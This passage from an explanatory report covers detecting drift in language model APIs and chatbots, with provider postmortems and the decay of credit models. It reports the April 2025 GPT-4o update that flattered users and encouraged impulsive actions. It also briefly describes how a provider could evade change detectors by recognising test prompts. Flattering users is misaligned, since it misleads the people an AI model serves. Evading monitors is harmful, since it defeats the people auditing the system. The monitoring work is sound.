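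Take an applicant whose known chance of rejection was 10% in March. The tester bets that it is now 40%. Each rejection multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each invitation multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. If the chance is still 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

If ten new runs include four rejections, the tester has 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or 22.5 units, which is enough for an alarm.

During long-term monitoring, the tester loses money on this simple bet while the system is stable, which delays a later alarm. After 30 runs with the expected three rejections, only about 0.001 units are left. If the chance of rejection then rises to 40%, an alarm takes about 31 more runs instead of ten. E-detectors avoid this delay by starting a new bet at every step. With repeated new bets, the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever raising one. *Learning to Detect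 Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies e-detectors to deployed language model applications.

Testers can also convert p-values into e-values. One valid formula, e = 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. That is well short of 20, because a test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence. Three independent p-values of 0.04 each become an e-value of 4, and their product is 64, which is more than enough. Testers can multiply e-values only if each new one is a fair bet given everything seen before. They can average e-values that depend on each other in any way, but they lose the protection against false alarms if they check the average repeatedly.

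Checking results before all the runs are finished can also reduce the number of runs needed. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with error rates of 5% in both directions. A test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test, which can stop early for either answer, needs about 139 on average.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to detect changes in a model's behaviour. The test sends the same prompts to an old and a new version and scores the answers for a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. The tester can also set a tolerance, which shrinks the winnings so that minor changes don't raise an alarm. In experiments with Llama 3 8B, the researchers gradually removed the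 model's safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the smallest of these changes almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes.

### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor combines several of these methods in one system that watches endpoints continuously. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it works:

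1. The system sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint, several times each, for a total of 800 requests with answers of a few tokens. It converts the answers into embeddings, which together form a fingerprint.
2. The first fingerprint becomes the baseline. The system takes a new one at regular intervals, typically every few hours.
3. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance between the new and the baseline answers, and then adds up the distances over all prompts.
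4. A permutation test turns the total into a p-value. It shuffles answers only within each prompt, which keeps the comparison paired.
5. The system uses e-values to combine the evidence from all p-values since the baseline. If the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change event, and the newest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

The researchers tested the system on models they ran themselves. After it had taken a few hourly fingerprints, they made one of five kinds of change without adjusting the monitor.

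| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. No single fingerprint gave enough evidence, but the small differences added up across fingerprints. The system recorded exactly one change event for each change, and none before the change or after setting the new baseline. This is encouraging, but there were too few fingerprints before each change to estimate how often the system would raise a false alarm over a year.

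Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they convert the p-values to e-values and combine them, or what threshold they use. This matters because every new fingerprint is compared with the same baseline. If that baseline is unusual, all later p-values will tend to be low together, and multiplying their e-values would overstate the evidence of a change.

The researchers also monitored several companies that serve the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change events, while nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered one. Over two days, each provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any other provider's, so the providers could be told apart even though they all offered nominally the same model. In December, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that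 it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

DeepInfra's result could have come from differences between machines rather than repeated changes to the model. An endpoint may spread its requests over several machines, and if most of the 800 requests for one fingerprint reach one machine and most of those for the next reach another, the two fingerprints will differ. The permutation test treats the 800 answers as interchangeable, so it would report a change each time. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that hardware differences can make a change event hard to distinguish from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. Comparing the new fingerprint with several baselines from different days, rather than just one, would help tell them apart.

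### Other change detectors

The other main detectors differ in the access they require, and the cheapest ones observe only a single token of output.

**Model equality testing** (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares longer texts. The paper uses about ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts, from both the endpoint and a reference, which can be a trusted copy of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is closely related to energy distance but uses similarity instead of distance. Similarity is the number of positions at which two texts have the same token or character, and the statistic measures how much more texts from one source resemble each other than they resemble texts from the other.

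In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, though it was weak at detecting a mild reduction in precision to 16 bits. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as different from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found a power below 20% against quantization of smaller models. It also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, so a flagged endpoint may still be running the right model.

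**Log-probability tracking** uses much less text but more information about each token. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, several times in each period. They average each token's log probability within each period, then run a permutation test on the average difference between the periods. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

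The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They could not confirm these directly, so they counted only very large jumps. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

**B3IT**, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works when an endpoint returns only text. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first output tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, the output switches between the tied tokens from run to run. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

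The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check uses only three answers per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three identical answers occur by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public change log confirmed that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

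The researchers compared the methods by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. B3IT reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year, based on hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, while model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67. In the earlier study, log-probability tracking reached about 0.92 for $0.14 a year, while model equality testing with its original settings reached 0.67 for $146. The developers of the cheaper methods ran both comparisons on a benchmark they built themselves, with mostly small changes to small models.

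| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | Text output | 800 short requests per fingerprint | Small changes for many hours; changes that appear only in long answers |
| Model equality testing | Text output and a reference sample | $67 to $146 a year for hourly checks | Mild quantization and other small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of endpoints returned | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Changes that affect only later tokens |
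| B3IT | Text output at a very low temperature, with a visible first token | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Endpoints without border inputs; changes that affect only later tokens |

Some of these limits are growing more important. The search found border inputs on up to 78% of the 131 endpoints tested, but the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because they did not show the first token. Models that reject a temperature of zero are also harder to monitor this way, because ordinary sampling produces different answers even without a tie. An endpoint with perfectly repeatable outputs would have no border inputs, but a tester could then treat any changed answer to a fixed prompt as evidence of a change.

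Testers who have their own copy of an open model can also use its logits. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks whether the endpoint's tokens rank as expected among the local ones. Outsiders cannot do this for closed models because they cannot run the weights.

If a detector always sends the same prompts, a provider could also evade it by recognising them and answering from the old model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because other prompts could reveal the inconsistency. Providers can also block cheap checks unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. This ruled out one-token requests there.

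None of these detectors can show whether a change matters to users. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. A detector can flag a harmless change in wording, and a small shift in the model may affect applicants near the cut-off. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. For a screening system, that could be a paired test on a fixed set of applications.

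## How have deployed chatbots and language model services drifted?

In 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse since its release that March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They gave the March and June versions the same 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version only 2.4%.

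All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the results didn't show a loss of capability. Companies often fine-tune a deployed model, which changes its behaviour, but they don't repeat the far more expensive pre-training that gives the model its abilities.

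Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. But 84% doesn't show that the March version of GPT-4 could test for primes. The researchers drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labeled numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by using only products of two primes above 30.

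The revised paper also explains most of the drop. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version mostly just answered yes or no, in about 4. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. On a harder task, counting certain numbers in a short interval, accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. Users got worse answers to this task, but because the June version skipped the intermediate steps, the result doesn't show that it had lost the ability to do it.

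The distinction made little practical difference to people who had built software on GPT-4. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that a prompt that worked in March could stop working in June either way.

### Five chatbots over 30 days

Researchers need to query the same service repeatedly to find out when it changed and whether it changed gradually, because a comparison of two versions can't show either. The most detailed recent example of this method is *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, which Oleg Vasilyev published in October 2026.

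Vasilyev tested five chatbot configurations through ordinary chat interfaces, where the provider chooses the model version, hidden instructions and search tools. They were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Each day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev submitted two lists to each configuration twice in fresh chats, with the second run straight after the first. On one list, the chatbots rated 40 actions of US presidents since Obama from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. On the other, they rated 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. They also stated their confidence in each score and gave a reason in at most 100 characters. This produced 600 runs and 16,500 judgments.

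| Two scores for the same presidential action | Average difference in points | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral: 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral: about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings: 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, switching to another provider's chatbot would have made a bigger difference than waiting 25 days. Large disagreements were rare. Two different chatbots scored the same action with opposite signs in 4.3% of cases. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day did so in under 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

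Scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, but the order of the items also changed from day to day. Vasilyev attributes the larger difference between days mostly to the order. This is plausible, because one more day of news can hardly change the judgment of events that are months or years old, and the larger difference appeared with every chatbot. The design can't confirm it, though. An extra run each day with the items in a new order would have measured the effect of order directly.

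The changes after the first day are better evidence of drift. Scores 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart, again with the exception of Mistral. List order can't explain this increase, because both comparisons used differently ordered lists.

### Three changes behind the interface

The daily averages also revealed three changes that lasted several days or longer.

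| Chatbot | When | Change in its judgments | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September to the end | Comments on actions grew from 31 to 90 characters; confidence in action scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5 | Renamed and missing menu options; the provider's release notes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments were 16% longer; reforms scored 3.41 instead of 3.67 | A different answer about its knowledge cutoff |
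| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | 8% or 14% of actions scored zero, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days | None |

Mistral's chatbot is the clearest case of drift. On 27 September, the interface renamed its incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. According to Mistral's release notes, the company was moving accounts to a new product in phases. Action scores became milder and moved 40% closer to the average of the other four chatbots. The new system was also more consistent, with the average difference between two runs on the same day falling from 0.66 to 0.46 points. For five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than those before it.

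The Sonnet change came to light because Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave the end of August 2026. A model's answers about itself are unreliable and would prove little alone, but Sonnet's comments and ratings changed on the same six days. On 22 September, in the middle of the period, Sonnet gave January again, and its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal for that day. Most likely, Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. It wasn't the next release, Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September.

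With Opus 5, only the judgments changed. Confidence fell by about half a point, and words of doubt such as "uncertain" became about twice as common in its comments. The length of the comments and the reported knowledge cutoff stayed the same, and Anthropic's published system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, had not changed since July. The judgments shifted together at both effort settings, which points to a shared cause. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

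The evidence for the Opus episode is weaker because Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days by looking at the data. A test on days chosen that way would exaggerate the result, so Vasilyev compared all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release on. Although four of the nine were ordinary days, 11 of 12 quantities still differed significantly. Like the tests for the other two changes, these were permutation tests, which treat the days as interchangeable. If neighbouring days tend to resemble each other anyway, the p-values are too low.

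### The consistency of the comments

To find out whether the chatbots also gave consistent reasons, Vasilyev treated their comments as a search problem:

1. Take one chatbot's 30 comments on one action, one from each day, and combine them into an average profile.
2. Take all 1,200 comments on the 40 actions from another chatbot, or from the same chatbot's other daily run.
3. Rank these comments by their similarity to the profile, in word use or in embeddings.
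4. Check how near the top the 30 comments on the same action are.

The score is the average precision. At each correct comment in the ranking, it takes the share of comments up to that point that are correct, and it averages these shares. If the only two correct comments ranked first and third, the average precision would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A random ranking of the comments on actions would score about 0.025.

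Comments from the same chatbot's other run had average similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95, depending on the measure. Comments on actions from other chatbots scored 0.80 to 0.84. The two Opus settings were almost interchangeable. The weakest pairs, Opus at maximum effort with Mistral or Gemini, scored 0.54 to 0.66. Mistral was the least consistent with itself on the actions, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for the others, which fits its change of system halfway through.

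These scores show that the comments were specific to each action, but not that the reasons were the same. Any comment on a vaccination campaign will probably mention vaccines, and two comments can share most of their words and still support opposite verdicts, as with the invented interview answers earlier. The test also merges comments from the whole month into each profile, so it would barely detect a gradual change in the reasons. A better test of drift would build the profiles from the first week's comments and use them to rank comments from the last week.

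### Steps, trends, episodes and cycles

The three changes have different shapes. Mistral's was a step, a sudden change that lasted. Those in Sonnet and Opus were temporary episodes. Drift can also take the form of a slow trend or a regular cycle. Suppose a screening system scores one application many times a week for six weeks, with these invented averages:

| Pattern | Weekly average scores | Change from first to last week |
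|---|---|---|
| Step | 70, 70, 70, 60, 60, 60 | −10 |
| Slow trend | 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60 | −10 |
| Temporary episode | 70, 70, 60, 60, 70, 70 | 0 |
| Cycle | 70, 60, 70, 60, 70, 60 | −10 |

A tester who compared only the first and last weeks would miss the episode and couldn't tell the other three apart.

Step changes stand out in the largest of these studies. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 election questions and put each in 22 forms, such as with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of over 12,000 prompts. The project cost more than $33,000, not counting free credits from two of the companies. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from that model's average answer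 to the same prompt over the whole period.

Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not have changed their answers, but the answers still shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift affected only GPT-4o and happened because the researchers had used the model's undated name, which OpenAI switched from the May version to the August version at that time.

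Cen and colleagues found no explanation for the other two. The step on 3 September is especially odd because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competing companies are unlikely to change several models on the same day, so the cause may lie in the researchers' own query software. According to a footnote, the Perplexity model in the study also changed on that date, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The shift was mild. When asked to predict the vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began with "It's not possible" before that date and "I apologize" after it.

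The answers also fluctuated from day to day without any lasting change, more for some models than for others. Cen and colleagues consider the cause poorly understood, because they had set the temperature to zero. The effect of batch size on rounding, described earlier, could explain at least some of the fluctuation. To save money, the researchers cut off all answers after 128 tokens, which hid changes. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected to a search engine often used these tokens to summarise the question, so its answers looked stable.

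**Slow trends** are harder to establish. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. The size of the shift depended on the topic and the model. The shift often coincided with the release of a new version, so at least part of the trend may be a series of small steps.

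Averaging can also make a single step look like a trend. In Vasilyev's study, the average difference between two Mistral scores rose steadily with the number of days between them, from 0.67 points after one day to about 1.0 after 25. Most of this rise came from the one change on day 15, because days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of it. The change separates 1 in 29 pairs of days that are one day apart, half of those ten days apart, and all of those 16 or more days apart. A plot of the daily averages shows the step clearly.

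**Temporary episodes** are easy to miss because infrequent tests may catch only a few of the unusual days. A weekly test on Sundays would have sampled Sonnet 5 on 13, 20 and 27 September and caught one of the six unusual days. The tester would probably have blamed that single odd result on chance.

**Cycles** have the least support. The main evidence is the daily and weekly rhythms that Tschisgale and Wulff found in a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. Its average score on their physics problem was 0.632 out of 1, and the periodic part of the variation spanned 0.139 from peak to trough. The researchers suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending some requests to a quantized copy of the model, but they did not test this.

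The researchers looked for rhythms with a Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves. They found no significant wave of exactly 24 hours, but did find waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours. They attribute these to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which produces waves with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits this explanation well, but the 30.9-hour wave fits it only roughly.

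The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it looks, however. The study found six significant waves, but it tested almost 90 frequencies at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce four or five. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so random sampling alone would give averages of ten runs a standard deviation of 0.26/√10, or 0.082. The study's figures imply that the actual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083, which leaves little room for a rhythm. Spreading a test over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, is still a sensible precaution, but other researchers need to confirm the rhythms with more runs and more than one physics problem.

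### Causes that providers have confirmed

Outsiders can usually see only that answers have changed. Providers have reported causes ranging from new training to faulty servers.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 is an example of drift caused by **new training**. The updated model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version of the model the next day, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, which each looked beneficial, together weakened the main training signal that had held flattery in check. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

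The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name.

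**Faulty servers** caused the problems that Anthropic described in September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a month of complaints to three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
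- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, a rewrite of the code that selects tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

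The compiler fault depended on the batch size and on which operations had run before, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. To a user, this looks like ordinary run-to-run variation, although the output distribution had changed. The routing fault would also have been hard to detect, because at 0.8% of requests, a test with 800 requests would contain about six affected answers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore met the fault repeatedly while others never saw it, and a monitor that used a single account could have fallen into either group.

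Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is true, Claude should not show the kind of load-driven cycle that Tschisgale and Wulff suspect in GPT-4o, and outsiders could test whether it does.

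**Changes to the product around the model** led to another series of complaints in spring 2026, about Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, making the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it instructed the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on the text between steps. One evaluation in a later, broader set of tests showed a 3% drop from that instruction. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

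None of this affected the API, through which other companies' software reaches the model. A tester monitoring the API would have found no drift in the weeks when Claude Code users got worse results.

### Complaints as leads

Users noticed both of Anthropic's problems before the company's tests detected them. Complaints are therefore a useful reason to investigate, but they are poor evidence of what changed. Anthropic says that in both cases the reports were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in user feedback. Complaints can also increase when a model hasn't changed. In the dispute over GPT-4, sceptics suggested that people were discovering more of its limits as they used it more.

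Complaints about drift are more useful when detailed logs support them. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model reads a file or runs a command). The audit found that, over time, Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that it reasoned less deeply. The symptoms were close to those in Anthropic's report, which does not verify every claim in the audit. Unlike repeated tests, logs of everyday work also reflect changes in the tasks. If a programmer moves from designing a system to fixing small errors, the tool will research less and edit more even if the model has not changed.

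At first, a provider's incident notice may give testers little more than a date to check against their existing measurements. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services and stated only that the company was investigating a potential issue.

Those measurements have to be made at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), arguing for continuous monitoring, points out that researchers typically can't find out what a chatbot would have answered last month. The employer in the recruitment example could resubmit an old application after a complaint, but without several stored runs from the earlier period, it would have nothing to compare the new scores with.

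### What a dated version fixes

Many providers let software developers request a dated version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name such as "gpt-4o". Developers call this pinning. The provider can switch the general name to a newer model, as OpenAI did during the study by Cen and colleagues. A dated name should always refer to the same trained weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Pinning removes the most obvious source of step changes, and the three months of data on a dated GPT-4o showed no significant upward or downward trend.

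The weights are only one part of the system that produces an answer, however.

| Part of the system | Does a dated version fix it? | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise | GPT-4o's general name moved to a newer version in October 2024 |
| Chips, compilers and token selection | No | Anthropic's compiler fault in August 2025 |
| Routing of requests to servers | No | Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers |
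| System prompt and default settings of a product | No | Claude Code in March and April 2026 |
| Search results and other outside information | No | News that reaches a chatbot through web search |

A developer who uses the API can control some of these parts by writing the system prompt, fixing the settings and switching off web search, but the provider still controls the chips and the routing. People who use a chatbot through its ordinary interface usually control even less. Vasilyev's study included a model that users selected as "Sonnet 5" throughout, even on the days when its behaviour and reported cutoff changed.

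Outsiders also can't easily check that a dated name still leads to the same weights. Cen and colleagues used dated versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Claude answers shifted on 3 September along with those of the GPT models. Either something changed at the provider and the dated names failed to keep behaviour constant, or pinning worked and the researchers' own software caused the shift. Nobody can tell which from the answers alone. It would have helped to run an unchanged open model on the researchers' own computer alongside the others, because a shift in its answers on the same date would have pointed to the query software.

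Dated versions also expire. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology noted that OpenAI maintained them for only a few months before requiring developers to switch. A company that pins its screening system to one version can avoid many small updates, but when the provider retires that version, the company faces all the differences between the old model and its replacement at once.

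## How do predictive models decay after deployment?

A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep it unchanged indefinitely, and many high-risk systems work this way. The model behind a credit score, a hospital's triage list or a fraud alarm is often a fixed formula, fitted once to past cases. Like the frozen model in the recruitment example, it can lose accuracy as the world changes, even though it still gives the same output for the same input. Rerunning a frozen test set can't reveal this loss, because the set contains only old cases and their outcomes.

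Suppose a lender's model predicts a 5% risk of default for every borrower in a group. Freelancers default three times as often as employees, but almost everyone in the training data was an employee, so the model gives employment type no weight.

| | Freelancers among borrowers | Employees who default | Freelancers who default | All borrowers who default | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2% | 5% | 15% | 5.2% | 5% |
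| After data drift | 40% | 5% | 15% | 9.0% | 5% |
| After concept drift | 2% | 9% | 15% | 9.1% | 5% |

With data drift, the mix of borrowers, written P(X), changes, but each group is as risky as before. With concept drift, the borrowers look the same on paper, but employees default more often, perhaps after a wave of layoffs. This is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

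Data drift makes the model less accurate here only because its risk estimate for freelancers was wrong from the start. If it had correctly estimated their risk at 15%, it would have stayed accurate however many of them borrowed.

### Measuring changes in the inputs

A lender sees who is applying long before it knows who will repay, so it can check for data drift at once. Banks mostly use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the shares of people in different bins, such as income bands. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula:

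PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the share of people in bin j when the lender built the model, and P_j is the share now.

| Income | At development | Now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 50% | 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.102 |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | −0.05 × ln(0.35/0.40) = 0.007 |
| High | 30% | 15% | −0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) = 0.104 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.213 |

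By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data checks for medical AI, counts anything above 0.2 as significant. The shift in the table is therefore small by the rule of thumb but significant by the *Metric Hub* threshold.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the table, the share of people with low incomes rose from 30% to 50%, a gap of 20 points, and the share with low or middle incomes rose from 70% to 85%, a gap of 15 points. The KS statistic is therefore 0.20. It needs bins with a natural order, so it doesn't suit an input such as whether someone applied online or at a branch. The PSI works for such inputs, but it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods.

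Sample size can make either method misleading. With very large samples, a KS test flags trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001. With small samples, the fixed PSI thresholds can cause false alarms. With ten bins and 100 new applicants, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.09.

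Neither measure shows why an input has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Concept drift shows up only in outcomes (called labels in machine learning), which can take a long time to arrive. If a lender accepts 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over the next year, it has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

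Solozobov also used 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club to test what a lender can detect in the meantime. In some versions of the data, the inputs changed. In another, only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, which is known as pure concept drift. The monitors of the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence showed no change in that version, because none of them uses outcomes. A lender that relies on such monitors therefore can't detect pure concept drift.

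US subprime mortgages show how large the resulting error can become. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it unchanged to later ones. The model used recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. For loans issued in 2006, the gap was 25.5 points.

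The researchers attribute this to lenders increasingly selling their loans to investors, who saw only the recorded facts. Lenders therefore had less reason to find out anything else, such as whether a borrower was about to lose their job. The result was concept drift, in which more of the borrowers with a given credit score were bad risks than before.

Falling house prices contributed to the later defaults, but they can't explain the errors for 2004, because prices kept rising for the next two years. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year and also gave it future house prices, about half of the error remained. Refitting alone reduced the gap for 2006 from 25.5 to 15.1 points. In practice, refitting would have helped less, because the two-year results for the 2004 loans were complete only at the end of 2006, when lenders had already issued that year's loans.

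### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how four standard types of model age on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided its squared error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

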